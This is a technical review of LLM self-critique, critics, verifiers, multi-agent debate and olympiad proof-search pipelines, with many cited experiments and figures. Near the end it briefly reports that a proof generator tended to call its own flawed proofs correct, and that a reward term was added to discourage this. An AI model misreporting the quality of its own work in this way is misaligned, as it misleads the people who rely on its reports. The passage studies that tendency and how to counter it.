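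A model can also abandon a right answer after reading a bad argument, even if nobody tells it that it is wrong. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write short arguments for wrong options on multiple-choice questions. They showed these arguments to models that had answered correctly, saying only that the reasoning supported another choice. Qwen3.5-35B changed 17.5 percent of its right answers, GPT-5.1 changed 23.4 percent and Llama 3.1 8B changed 97.3 percent. All seven models tested had their reasoning modes switched off, so they may change fewer right answers in normal use.

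Results also varied by subject, with the models changing an average of 20.9 percent of their right answers in elementary mathematics and 80.8 percent in moral disputes. Some of the changes on moral questions may be reasonable, because the official answers are more open to argument. But open-ended writing is more like those questions than like arithmetic, so a model that revises essays in a loop may be especially easy to mislead.

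This experiment closely resembles what happens after a mistaken self-critique, when the model sees its correct answer followed by a plausible argument against it. In a self-critique loop, the argument also comes from the model, which seems to make things worse. Every model changed more of its answers when the prompt described an argument as the model's own earlier reasoning. The average increase was 7.1 points, and for Qwen3.5-4B it was 18.7. Leaving the critique's source out of the prompt is an easy change to test.

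A low rate of changed answers is not enough reason to choose a model, because a model that ignores all arguments would also have one. Nikeghbal and colleagues didn't test whether good arguments could correct wrong answers. They do cite an earlier experiment in which models often gave in to a counterargument during a conversation, yet could pick out the correct response when they saw the two side by side. You could run a similar test on cases from your own records in which a right answer became wrong, showing the model both versions in a new conversation, in random order and without the critique. If it usually picks the original answer, it can still recognise the right answer, and the conversation probably caused the error. If it usually picks the revised answer, it would probably have made the same mistake without any pressure.

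A model can also lose a right answer gradually, without being challenged. In the programming part of their experiment, Javaji and colleagues showed each model only its latest program and a request to improve it after the first turn, without repeating the original task. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on up to 90 percent of problems at the first turn, but pass rates often fell close to zero by the fourth. Without the task in the prompt, a model could easily change something the tests required while making the program faster or tidier. Repeating the task in every revision prompt would show how much of the loss came from leaving it out.

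## Giving the critic tests, tools, criteria or a second model

A model that misses its own mistakes or gives up right answers needs better evidence about which answers are wrong. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks the possible signals from strongest to weakest, starting with formal verifiers and ending with a model's opinion of its own work. It notes that systems with stronger signals have also improved more. The table follows roughly the same order.

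| Source of feedback | What it adds | Errors that still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or exact solver | Whether the solution satisfies a formal statement, and often which step fails | A formal statement that doesn't match the real problem |
| Program tests | What the program does on particular inputs | Faults on inputs that nobody tested |
| Retrieval or calculator | A fact from a source, or the result of a sum | A poor source, or the right result of the wrong sum |
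| Written criteria | What a good answer should contain | Faults that nobody listed |
| Trained critic | A learned judgement about likely faults | Unfamiliar faults, plus false alarms |
| Another prompted model | A second opinion | Mistakes that both models make, plus false alarms |

### Exact checkers

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so the remaining risk is mostly that the formal statement doesn't match the intended claim. For instance, in some proof languages, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, and someone who forgets this can prove something they didn't intend.

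Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared exact checkers with self-checking. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four sets: the Game of 24, graph colouring (colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour), Blocksworld (planning how to restack blocks) and Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the same planning problems with unrelated words. The loops ran for up to 15 rounds and kept all earlier attempts in the prompt. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

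| Procedure | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Loop in which GPT-4 checks itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Loop with an exact checker that says only "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Loop with an exact checker that names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Up to 15 fresh attempts with an exact checker | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |

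Self-checking lowered accuracy on three of the four sets, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct solutions and went on revising them. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. It judged 72.4 percent of colourings correctly, but would have scored 76.4 percent by rejecting every one. Self-checking helped in ordinary Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected only 15 percent of correct plans.

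Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier, and that the content of the critique matters little. The results for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld fit that conclusion. But in ordinary Blocksworld, naming the first error solved 19 more problems than 15 fresh attempts did, so the explanation clearly helped. Fresh attempts use fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with every failure, and 25 of them solved 42 percent of the number puzzles.

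Newer models are much better at checking some kinds of answers. In Stav and colleagues' satisfiability tests, most changed less than 1 percent of their right answers to wrong ones. But the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost 33 points on the Game of 24 when it revised its own answers. A few lines of code would have prevented that by stopping the revisions at the first correct expression. GPT-4's planning scores are a poor guide to current models, though neither of these experiments involved planning.

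### Tests, tools and criteria

Program tests are nearly as convenient as an exact checker but cover only some inputs. Suppose a program finds the largest number in a list by starting from 0 and switching to any larger number it meets. It correctly returns 8 for the list 3, 8, 5, but it returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. If the public tests include no such list, the loop accepts the program, which then fails the hidden tests. Errors of this kind limited how much repeated sampling could help in Stroebl and colleagues' experiments.

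Error reports still help models repair code. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) returned execution errors to seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two sets of short programming tasks, and all seven improved when allowed up to five attempts. If the same tests are used to stop the loop and to score the result, the score can't fall, because programs that pass are never revised. A second set of tests, kept out of the loop, shows how many repairs fix the program rather than just pass the first tests.

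A model can check a factual answer by looking it up, much as it can check code by running it. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) was an early system in which the model checked its answer with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, then used the results to revise it. Stechly and colleagues credit its developers with first noticing that self-critique could do worse than sound verification. A retrieved document can supply a fact that the model never learned, but the model still has to search for the right thing and recognise a bad source.

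Calculators have a similar weakness. In the drinks problem, a model that forgot the spilled litre would enter two-thirds of 10 plus three-fifths of 15. The calculator would correctly return 15.67, but the answer to the problem would still be wrong.

Written criteria suit answers that no program can check, and they made a large difference on RefineBench. Without them, a reviser may improve whatever is easiest. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation, with nine models and seven language pairs, in which refinement mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. It did less for adequacy (how faithfully the translation conveys the original). A criterion such as "every event in the original appears in the translation" would direct the reviser to adequacy, though somebody still has to judge whether the translation meets it.

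### Training a critic

OpenAI trained CriticGPT (2024) to find faults so that human reviewers would miss fewer of them. *Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) points out that CriticGPT aimed for high recall (catching most of the real faults) rather than high precision (being right in most of its reports). It also invented faults, which is less of a problem when a person reads the reports. Suppose a critic examines 100 programs, catches nine of the ten faulty ones and wrongly reports faults in 30 of the 90 sound ones. A reviewer can spend some time dismissing the 30 false alarms, but an automatic loop would try to repair 30 programs that already worked.

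Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B to check solutions one step at a time. They kept a critique as a training example if it found an error in a wrong solution and led to a correct revision, or if it found no error in a correct solution. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the training raised single-attempt accuracy from 50.4 to 57.6 percent. Letting the trained model criticise and revise its answers, with up to 64 revisions per problem, added only another 0.2 points.

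The critic was more useful as a filter than in a revision loop. When it discarded suspect solutions before a vote over 512 attempts, accuracy rose from 65.4 to 68.4 percent. A false alarm then removes only one of the 512 votes, whereas in a revision loop it can cause the only answer to be replaced. On AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, however, the same model gained 3.9 points from revision and 0.2 from filtering.

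Open-ended writing has no right answer to train on. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, used a judge model that read the draft, the critique and the revision together. The judge rewarded critiques that identified a real weakness, that the writer followed, and that improved the aspect they addressed. Both the writer and the critic were copies of Qwen3-8B. The table shows how different kinds of feedback affected the same drafts on WritingBench, before any further training of the writer.

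| Feedback on the draft | Average score after revision | Gain over the draft |
|---|---|---|
| No critique, only a request to revise | 73.30 | 0.97 |
| Generic critique | 73.34 | 1.01 |
| Trained critic's comments on a different text | 72.88 | 0.55 |
| Critique from an untrained 120-billion-parameter model | 73.82 | 1.49 |
| Critique from the trained 8-billion-parameter critic | 75.11 | 2.78 |

A second draft without critique would have produced about a third of the trained critic's gain. The rest depended on the critiques matching the text, since critiques of a different text gave worse results than none. The large untrained critic added only half a point to what the writer achieved alone. These controls are easy to copy, and shuffling the critiques is an especially good way to test whether a writer uses them.

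Larger critics generally wrote critiques that a judge rated more highly, but the writer didn't reliably follow those critiques more closely or improve more. Larger writers benefited more from the same critique. A critic trained for the writer that would use it also did better than critics trained for smaller writers.

### Small critics and their false alarms

If the critic's size matters so little, using a small one could save money. Yang tested this in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, using six sizes of Qwen3 and four of Gemma 3 on five benchmarks. Even a small critic was consistently better than none, and making it larger changed little. Using a small model to revise the answers was riskier, because one that was too small could make them worse.

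Code may be an exception. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, from an ICLR 2026 workshop, finds that Self-Refine often lowers pass@1 on LiveCodeBench. The critic models reported nonexistent flaws in working programs, and the writer model introduced real bugs while trying to fix them. This happened even when the critic was the same size as the writer, and smaller critics made it worse.

They also raised the total cost, because each false alarm triggers another revision. Suppose a call to the writer or a large critic costs 10 cents, and a call to a small critic costs 1 cent. If the large critic accepts the first draft, the total is 20 cents. If the small critic triggers two needless revisions before accepting, the total for three drafts and three critiques is 33 cents.

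These results may be compatible. Yang's benchmarks come from several domains, and an unnecessary change can break a program but usually does little harm to an essay. For code, it is therefore more useful to measure the critic's false-alarm rate on programs known to work than its price per call.

### A different model as reviewer

A model reviewing its own work may repeat its mistakes. *Adversarial Review* (2026) uses this to explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a Self-Refine test, solved 77 percent of 105 LiveCodeBench tasks both before and after revising. The obvious remedy is to have another company's model do the review.

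*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench tasks. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, couldn't run code, and returned a complete program. The recovery and harm rates below come from the paper's counts of repaired and broken programs.

| Writer | Reviewer | Tasks solved (%) | Recovery rate (%) | Harm rate (%) | Cost per task |
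|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6 | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5 | 64 | 7 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7 | 79 | 6 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4 | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4 | 30 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8 | 30 | 12 | $0.38 |

Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's programs by 18 points, but GPT-5.5's review made Claude's programs worse, breaking 13 of the 106 that worked and repairing three of the ten that didn't. Xiang and colleagues recommend using Claude to review GPT-5.5 and not the reverse. But anyone who can use both models may do better simply to let Claude write the program alone. In their tests, this solved slightly more tasks than having Claude review GPT-5.5's drafts, at about half the cost.

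The reviewers returned whole programs, so it is also unclear how much reviewing they did. Claude may have corrected GPT-5.5's drafts or largely solved the problems again. GPT-5.5's 13-point gain from reviewing its own work has the same two possible explanations, and testing a second attempt without the draft would help to distinguish them. Which model should review the other could easily change with the next release of either, so it needs retesting each time.

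### Why debate often adds little to a vote

In a multi-agent debate, several models or copies of one model each answer a question, read the others' answers and reasoning, and answer again. After a few rounds, a vote usually decides the final answer.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of discussion from that of voting. With five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 62.0 percent for a single attempt, 69.9 for the best form of debate and 72.4 for a vote on the first answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 72.1, 73.8 and 76.9. Voting also took fewer model calls, since it needed none after the first round. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) cites other work finding that, at equal budgets, debate between copies of one model frequently fails to beat voting.

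However, Qwen's average doesn't show how much the results differed by benchmark. Voting won by 23 points on simple arithmetic and 5 on GSM8K, but the best form of debate did as well or slightly better on the other five benchmarks.

Choi and colleagues explain the general result with a model of how beliefs change. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight, and the chance that it states an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. When it reads the other answers, it adds one to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it. Suppose the weights add up to $A$, the right answer's share is $p$, and the agent reads $n$ answers that are each right with probability $q$ on average. Its expected share for the right answer is then

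$$\frac{A\,p+n\,q}{A+n}$$

If $q=p$, this equals $p$. For example, an agent with weights of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one has $p=0.6$. If it reads five answers from agents like itself, three will be right on average, and its new share will be 9/15, which is still 0.6. The share rises to 0.67 if four are right and falls to 0.53 if two are. The share is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

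The theorem concerns each agent's belief, but debate can also make the group's vote less accurate. If five independent agents are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 68.3 percent of the time. If discussion brings all five to the same answer without changing their average accuracy, the vote is right only 60 percent of the time, because the agents' errors are no longer independent.

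*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) finds signs of this in practice. It compares debate among three agents with the same number of rounds of reflection. Debate improved only a little on the initial vote. The share of questions on which all three agreed on a wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher after debate than after reflection.

### What the theorem leaves out

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agents' neighbours believe in the right answer, on average, as strongly as the agents themselves do, which is true of identical copies that all read one another. The second is that agents respond only to how many others gave each answer, so a decisive counterexample has no more influence than a bare assertion.

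Changing the second assumption changes the conclusion. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the theorem with a rival theory by Hu and colleagues, in which agents infer an underlying concept from one another's responses and debate can beat a vote under certain conditions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that belief in the right answer tends to rise if agents give more weight to confident answers and confidence tracks correctness. That last condition is hard to meet because models are often confidently wrong.

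Choi and colleagues also tried biasing the agents toward correct answers. When agents kept any correct answer they reached, Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71 to 83 percent, but this method requires the answer key. A practical version, in which agents sometimes adopted the majority's answer, reached at most 76.3 percent, just below a plain majority vote.

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether real models respond to reasons. They took debates in which the agents had proposed both right and wrong answers, removed the stated answers from a sound and an unsound argument of matched length, and showed each argument to a model. The sound argument left the model more favourable to the right answer in all four combinations of model and benchmark, which counting alone can't explain.

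This gives debate a way to beat a vote, but only on questions where somebody has the right answer and the majority doesn't. If $H$ is the share of such questions, $N$ the share on which nobody starts with the right answer, and $V$ the share that the vote already gets right, then debate changes accuracy by

$$H R+N I-V L$$

where $R$ and $I$ are the shares of the first two groups that debate gets right, and $L$ is the share of the third that it spoils. Take a panel with $H=0.2$, $N=0.2$ and $V=0.6$. If debate rescues 40 percent of the outvoted answers, finds 5 percent of the missing ones and spoils 15 percent of the vote's successes, the gains of 8 points and 1 point exactly cancel the loss of 9.

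Zhao and colleagues observed both outcomes. Across four panels and five benchmarks, having a model pick the final answer from the first proposals scored 76.5 percent. Having it pick after two or three rounds of debate scored 78.3 to 78.5 percent, so the debate itself added about 2 points. But on one set of mathematics problems, all four panels built from OLMo 3 7B ended with lower scores than their initial vote, even though right answers had been proposed and outvoted on 3 to 6 percent of the questions.

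### Different errors and different information

A panel of models is more likely to include a right answer when its members fail on different questions. Zhao and colleagues made many copies of a model, adding a little random noise to the weights of each, then chose four that could together answer as many practice questions as possible, rather than the four with the best individual scores. Over five runs, these panels beat ordinary debate by an average of 1.5 points with Qwen3 4B and 2.0 with OLMo 3 7B. A version that relied on agreement among the copies instead of an answer key gained about 1 point.

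Giving copies of a model different roles is easier but less dependable. When Choi and colleagues assigned personas such as doctor and psychologist, the best debate scored 84.2 percent on medical questions, compared with 82.4 percent for the vote. On GSM8K, where the personas included a mathematician and a lawyer, the vote beat debate by 93.7 to 89.0 percent.

Agents can also start with different information. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.4-mini forecast 375 events from a prediction market, with up to 30 documents about each event. All three copies received the most relevant half of the documents, and each received a different part of the rest. They made forecasts, read one another's probabilities and reasons, and then forecast again. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast and the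 outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25.

| Procedure | Brier score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Divided evidence, no discussion | 0.206 | 74.1 |
| Divided evidence, probabilities shared without reasons | 0.211 | 70.4 |
| Every agent sees all the evidence, with discussion | 0.193 | 75.7 |
| Divided evidence, with discussion | 0.178 | 77.9 |
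| Divided evidence, with a third round | 0.196 | 75.7 |

Sharing reasons along with forecasts made the largest difference. Without reasons, an agent that sees another agent's forecast of 80 percent can't tell which document prompted it, and discussion did slightly worse than no discussion. Li and colleagues say that removing the division of evidence eliminates most of the benefit of discussion, but their support for this claim is weaker. In three repeated runs, the full method averaged 0.189 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so its advantage over the group in which every agent saw all the evidence could be largely due to chance. Dividing the evidence makes most sense when there is too much for one model to read carefully, or when different people hold documents that they can't share in full.

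## A complete system worked through: olympiad proofs

Working systems usually combine several of these procedures. One of the best documented is the system that NVIDIA, the chip company, entered in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). This contest for school students has six problems worth seven points each, set over two sessions of four and a half hours. Contestants must write full proofs, so a correct answer with a gap in the argument loses points. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and the computation it used. The system writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, with no formal proof checker, tools or internet access.

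The system uses three versions of one large model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. NVIDIA had already released the general version. The SFT version (for supervised fine-tuning) was trained further on proofs written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, along with revisions and judgments of proofs. The RL version (for reinforcement learning) was trained on its own attempts, with a verifier's score as the reward.

### One problem, step by step

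Problem 2 shows the whole procedure because none of the first attempts was accepted. Each of the three versions wrote 16 proofs from each of eight prompts, for a total of 384. The prompts steer the model towards different methods, such as building a chain of small lemmas, comparing at least three routes, or trying to break the proof before finishing it.

The RL and SFT versions then each judged every proof eight times, without seeing a reference solution. Each judgment included a written critique and a score: 1 for a complete and correct proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with fatal errors. The system accepted a proof only if it scored 1 in all 16 judgments.

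When no proof passes, the system takes the 16 with the highest scores and attaches up to eight critiques to each. Each of the three versions then writes four revisions of every selected proof, which makes 192 new proofs. The system judges these the same way and adds them to the pool of earlier proofs. On Problem 2, a revised proof passed in this second round. If none had passed, the system would have picked the best 16 from the whole pool and revised again, for up to eight rounds.

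The search produces up to three finalists, one from each version. Each version grades every finalist 16 times on the contest's scale of 0 to 7, and the proof with the highest average of its 48 scores goes to the official graders. The official graders gave the proof of Problem 2 full marks.

| Problem | Points | Round that produced the proof | Tokens used by then (millions) | GPU-hours used by then |
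|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5.57 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 227 | 479.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 106 | 240.9 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 20.4 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 36.4 | 76.7 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 312 | 612.9 |
| Total | 30 | – | 707 | 1,464.4 |

The system scored 30 out of 42 points, one above the cutoff for a gold medal. The full run used 2.31 billion tokens and 4,785 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 530 NVIDIA GB200 chips running for all nine hours. It used this much because the system finishes any round it has started and kept working on Problems 3 and 6 until time ran out. The extra hours didn't help during the contest, since all six submitted proofs were ready within 100 minutes. The system was left running after the deadline and found a better proof of Problem 6 after 8 hours and 25 minutes. Independent mathematicians unofficially gave that proof 4 points.

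A gold medal doesn't show how much the search added. Cline, a company that makes a coding tool, reports in its post *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* that DeepSeek V4 Flash also scored 30 on these problems for about 12 cents, though the grading was unofficial. Moshkov and colleagues' experiments on other problems are better evidence of what each part of their system contributes.

### What revision added

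The development set had 30 problems, 20 of them new and unpublished. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 graded each chosen proof from 0 to 7, so the maximum total was 210 points. The table shows how many problems had an accepted proof after each round. The final score also counts the best available proof for each problem where the system accepted none.

| Versions used | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 8 | Final score |
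|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 23 | 162 |
| RL | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 23 | 180 |
| SFT | 10 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 21 | 165 |
| All three | 13 | 23 | 24 | 24 | 25 | 188 |

Revision more than doubled every version's count, and more attempts alone probably don't explain this. For the RL version, a round of 128 revisions raised the number of accepted problems from 7 to 12, while in a separate test 128 more attempts from scratch raised it only from 13 to 14. The two tests used different acceptance rules, so the comparison is rough.

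This still contrasts with Gu and colleagues' finding that fresh attempts beat revision loops. Their loops revised a single line of answers, whereas this system revises the best 16 proofs from a large pool, so a bad first attempt does less harm.

Later rounds can also add errors. After round 3, the three-version system accepted a proof for only one more problem, in round 6, and the jury scored that proof 0.

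### A second version or more attempts

The three-version run used more computation than the others, so Moshkov and colleagues also compared different ways of allocating tokens to first attempts. In this comparison, the RL version did all the judging, and a proof needed eight perfect scores out of eight.

| First attempts per problem | Tokens (billions) | Problems with an accepted proof | Score of the top-ranked proofs |
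|---|---|---|---|
| 128 RL | 0.76 | 13 | 135 |
| 256 RL | 1.59 | 14 | 139 |
| 64 SFT | 0.80 | 7 | 121 |
| 128 RL and 64 SFT | 1.55 | 15 | 159 |
| 128 RL and 128 SFT | 2.36 | 18 | 159 |
| 128 from each of the three | 2.67 | 18 | 158 |

Doubling the RL attempts added 4 points. Using about the same number of extra tokens on the SFT version instead added 24, even though that version scored lower by itself. With 128 attempts from each, five of the 18 accepted problems had an accepted proof only from the SFT version, and doubling the RL attempts produced an accepted proof for only one of those five. The SFT version may fail on different problems because it was trained on another developer's proofs. Adding the general version added no accepted problems in the first round, so a third model doesn't always help.

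Several more elaborate ideas also failed to improve the final results:

- Giving each revision a summary of lessons from other attempts sped up the early rounds, but ended with 42 accepted problems out of 51, against 44 for the ordinary method.
- Ranking proofs by how few zeros they had received, instead of by average score, also ended at 44.
- Asking the model to combine four dissimilar proofs solved 22 of 47 problems in one round. Revising one proof at a time also solved 22, and 21 of them were the same.
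- Screening first attempts with three judgments instead of up to 64 saved computation but dropped good starting points. In 44 percent of the problems tested, it discarded the flawed proof that the ordinary method later revised into an accepted one.

The last result shows the same failure as pruning the right branch in a tree search. Experts checked 14 of the accepted proofs that screening would have prevented and found 13 fully correct.

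### Why all 16 judgments have to agree

To test the acceptance rule, Moshkov and colleagues took 300 proofs from the development run, deliberately including many difficult cases. They counted a proof as right if the outside jury gave it a 7. Their percentages imply that 123 proofs were right and 177 were wrong, which gives the counts in the last column.

| Judges and rule | Wrong proofs accepted (%) | Right proofs rejected (%) | Right and wrong proofs accepted |
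|---|---|---|---|
| General, 8 of 8 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 95 and 56 |
| RL, 8 of 8 | 12.4 | 64.2 | 44 and 22 |
| SFT, 8 of 8 | 4.5 | 69.1 | 38 and 8 |
| RL and SFT, 16 of 16 | 1.1 | 81.3 | 23 and 2 |
| RL and SFT, 14 of 16 | 17.0 | 59.4 | 50 and 30 |
| RL and SFT, 12 of 16 | 25.4 | 30.9 | 85 and 45 |

The false-acceptance rate of 1.1 percent is the share of wrong proofs that are accepted. Of the accepted proofs, 2 in 25, or 8 percent, are wrong. If 14 votes were enough for acceptance, 30 in 80, or 37.5 percent, would be wrong.

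A false rejection does much less harm here than a false acceptance, so rejecting four correct proofs out of five is less of a problem than it sounds. A rejected proof keeps its high average score, so the system will probably revise it in the next round, and may submit it anyway if nothing passes. A false acceptance stops the search with a wrong proof. The damage could spread further in an agent that builds on its own results. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes two later mathematics systems, Danus and Ansatz, that accept intermediate claims when a model reviewer approves them, so a mistaken claim could end up in many later proofs.

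The high rejection rate isn't just bad luck with one stray objection. If 16 independent judgments each passed a right proof 90 percent of the time, unanimity would reject

$$1-0.9^{16}=0.815$$

of right proofs, which is close to the measured rate. But allowing two objections would then cut the rate to 21 percent, and in reality it fell only to 59. Of the 100 right proofs that unanimity rejected, 73 had at least three judgments against them. The judges tend to object to the same proofs, so a slightly looser rule recovers fewer right proofs than independent votes would suggest.

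### Errors that every judge shared

Both wrong proofs that passed had perfect scores from all three versions of Nemotron, eight times out of eight. One had only a minor formal flaw, and the jury gave it 6. The other, which got 0, relied on an invalid argument about rearranging columns, and a counterexample disproves its answer. The jury of models from other developers caught this error, but more judgments from Nemotron would be unlikely to, as with any shared bias in self-evaluation.

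But that jury also made an error, scoring the contest proofs too high. The system's scores at the deadline implied a total of about 32 points, as did the jury's, while the official graders gave 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6. If the four solved problems account for 28 of the 32 points, the system and the jury each gave the other two proofs a total of about 4 points, twice what they earned. The search did continue on both problems, as it does when no proof has passed unanimously, so the acceptance rule seems to have worked better there than the scores did.

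This also makes the 1.1 percent less certain, because it was calculated by taking the jury's grades as correct. Any wrong proof that the jury also overrated to 7 counts as a right one. A strong correlation with human grades wouldn't rule out such overrating. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 between its automatic proof grader and experts, but a grader that gave every proof one point more than the experts did would have a correlation of 1.

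### Earlier systems with the same design

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used a single model for every role. The model writes a proof, tries to improve it, and then grades it under a separate prompt that forbids repairs. When grading, it distinguishes critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. An optional step removes mistaken objections before the model revises the proof. The program accepts a proof that passes five checks out of five.

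With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5, this pipeline solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025. In the baseline tests, run independently by *MathArena* (2025), each model picked the best of its own 32 proofs for human grading, and the three scored 31.6, 21.4 and 38.1 percent respectively. The gap is large but hard to interpret, because Huang and Yang ran their procedure an unstated number of times per problem and didn't match the computation used in the baselines.

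MathArena's own test of the pipeline is better evidence. On a 2025 contest for university students, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5 percent with the pipeline and 57.7 percent alone. Some of that gain may come from more reasoning, since Gemini almost always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first draft of a solution to an IMO problem.

All three models failed Problem 6 of IMO 2025. Gemini's proof relied on the false assumption that every tile in a grid lies entirely to one side of the uncovered squares. The first successful runs on Problems 1 and 2 used hints, such as a suggestion to try induction. Later runs succeeded without hints but used more computation. Huang and Yang describe their verifier as quite reliable but didn't measure how often it was right.

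Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained the verifier instead of only prompting it. A verifier rewarded for matching experts' scores can give a bad proof the right score while reporting faults that don't exist. They therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported faults are real. With its help, the average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as rated by the meta-verifier.

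They also found that a generator asked to assess its own proof tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. To discourage this, they rewarded the generator with

$$R=0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof and $R_Z$ measures how accurate the self-assessment is. If the proof is worthless, claiming that it is perfect earns 0, while correctly describing its faults earns 0.24. Moshkov and colleagues dropped this second term when they trained their RL version.

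In its largest search, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs, judges each one 64 times and revises for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 judgments. Experts judged that it solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. The gain over a single attempt is less clear. Average proof quality rose substantially when the model could revise up to seven times, but the team's own verifier graded those proofs, and the generator had been trained to score well with it. The model still had difficulty with the hardest olympiad problems.

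Google DeepMind's Aletheia extends the design from contest problems to research problems. It has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all built on Gemini. The verifier can accept a proof, send it to the reviser for minor fixes, or send the problem back to the generator to start over (Google DeepMind, 2026). Starting over avoids repeatedly revising a proof whose approach is hopeless.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) compares Aletheia with Deep Think, a Gemini system that already explores several ideas in parallel. On 30 olympiad-style problems, Aletheia scored 93 percent and beat Deep Think at every level of computation tested. On 13 research problems that Aletheia had solved, Deep Think used twice the computation and solved only 8. This second comparison is biased towards Aletheia because the researchers chose the problems from its successes,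 and Deep Think might have solved others that Aletheia missed.

Aletheia's record is weaker when all the problems it tried are counted. Feng and colleagues gave an earlier version 700 questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed and that were listed as open. It returned 212 answers that its verifier had passed, and human graders reached a clear verdict on 200. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and only 13 correct for the question as Erdős intended it.

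A judge can look much worse on hard problems simply because right proofs are rare. Take Nemotron's rates, where 18.7 percent of right proofs pass and 1.1 percent of wrong ones do. If half the candidates are right, 94 percent of the accepted proofs are right. If only one candidate in a hundred is right, the figure falls to

$$\frac{0.01\times0.187}{0.01\times0.187+0.99\times0.011}\approx0.15$$

A stricter judge can help. *QED* (2026), an open-source system that keeps its prover and verifier in separate contexts, accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17 acceptances. With so few cases, though, the true error rate among accepted proofs could plausibly be as high as 16 percent.

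A later version of Aletheia did better on ten unpublished research problems from the FirstProof collection. In each of two runs, it answered the same six problems and declined the other four. For each of the six, a majority of experts accepted at least one of the two answers, but one run got only four right and the other five. The score of six is therefore a pass@2 result that relied on experts to pick the better answer.

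### Why proofs suit critique

A proof has to contain its own justification, so a critic can test each step against the lines before it. A single counterexample can settle a disagreement. Many faults are local, such as a missing case, so a revision can fix them and keep the rest. Contest problems suit search especially well because each has a known solution of a few pages, which makes it reasonable to keep searching after hundreds of failures.

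Unanimity would be much harder to use on an essay or a piece of advice, where 16 careful readers could all have reasonable objections to a good answer. It suits people who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. Feng and colleagues think many mathematicians would make that trade because checking a proof takes so much expert time, but someone who needs a decision today might not. Rejecting a good answer by mistake does little harm only when there is enough time and computation for another round.

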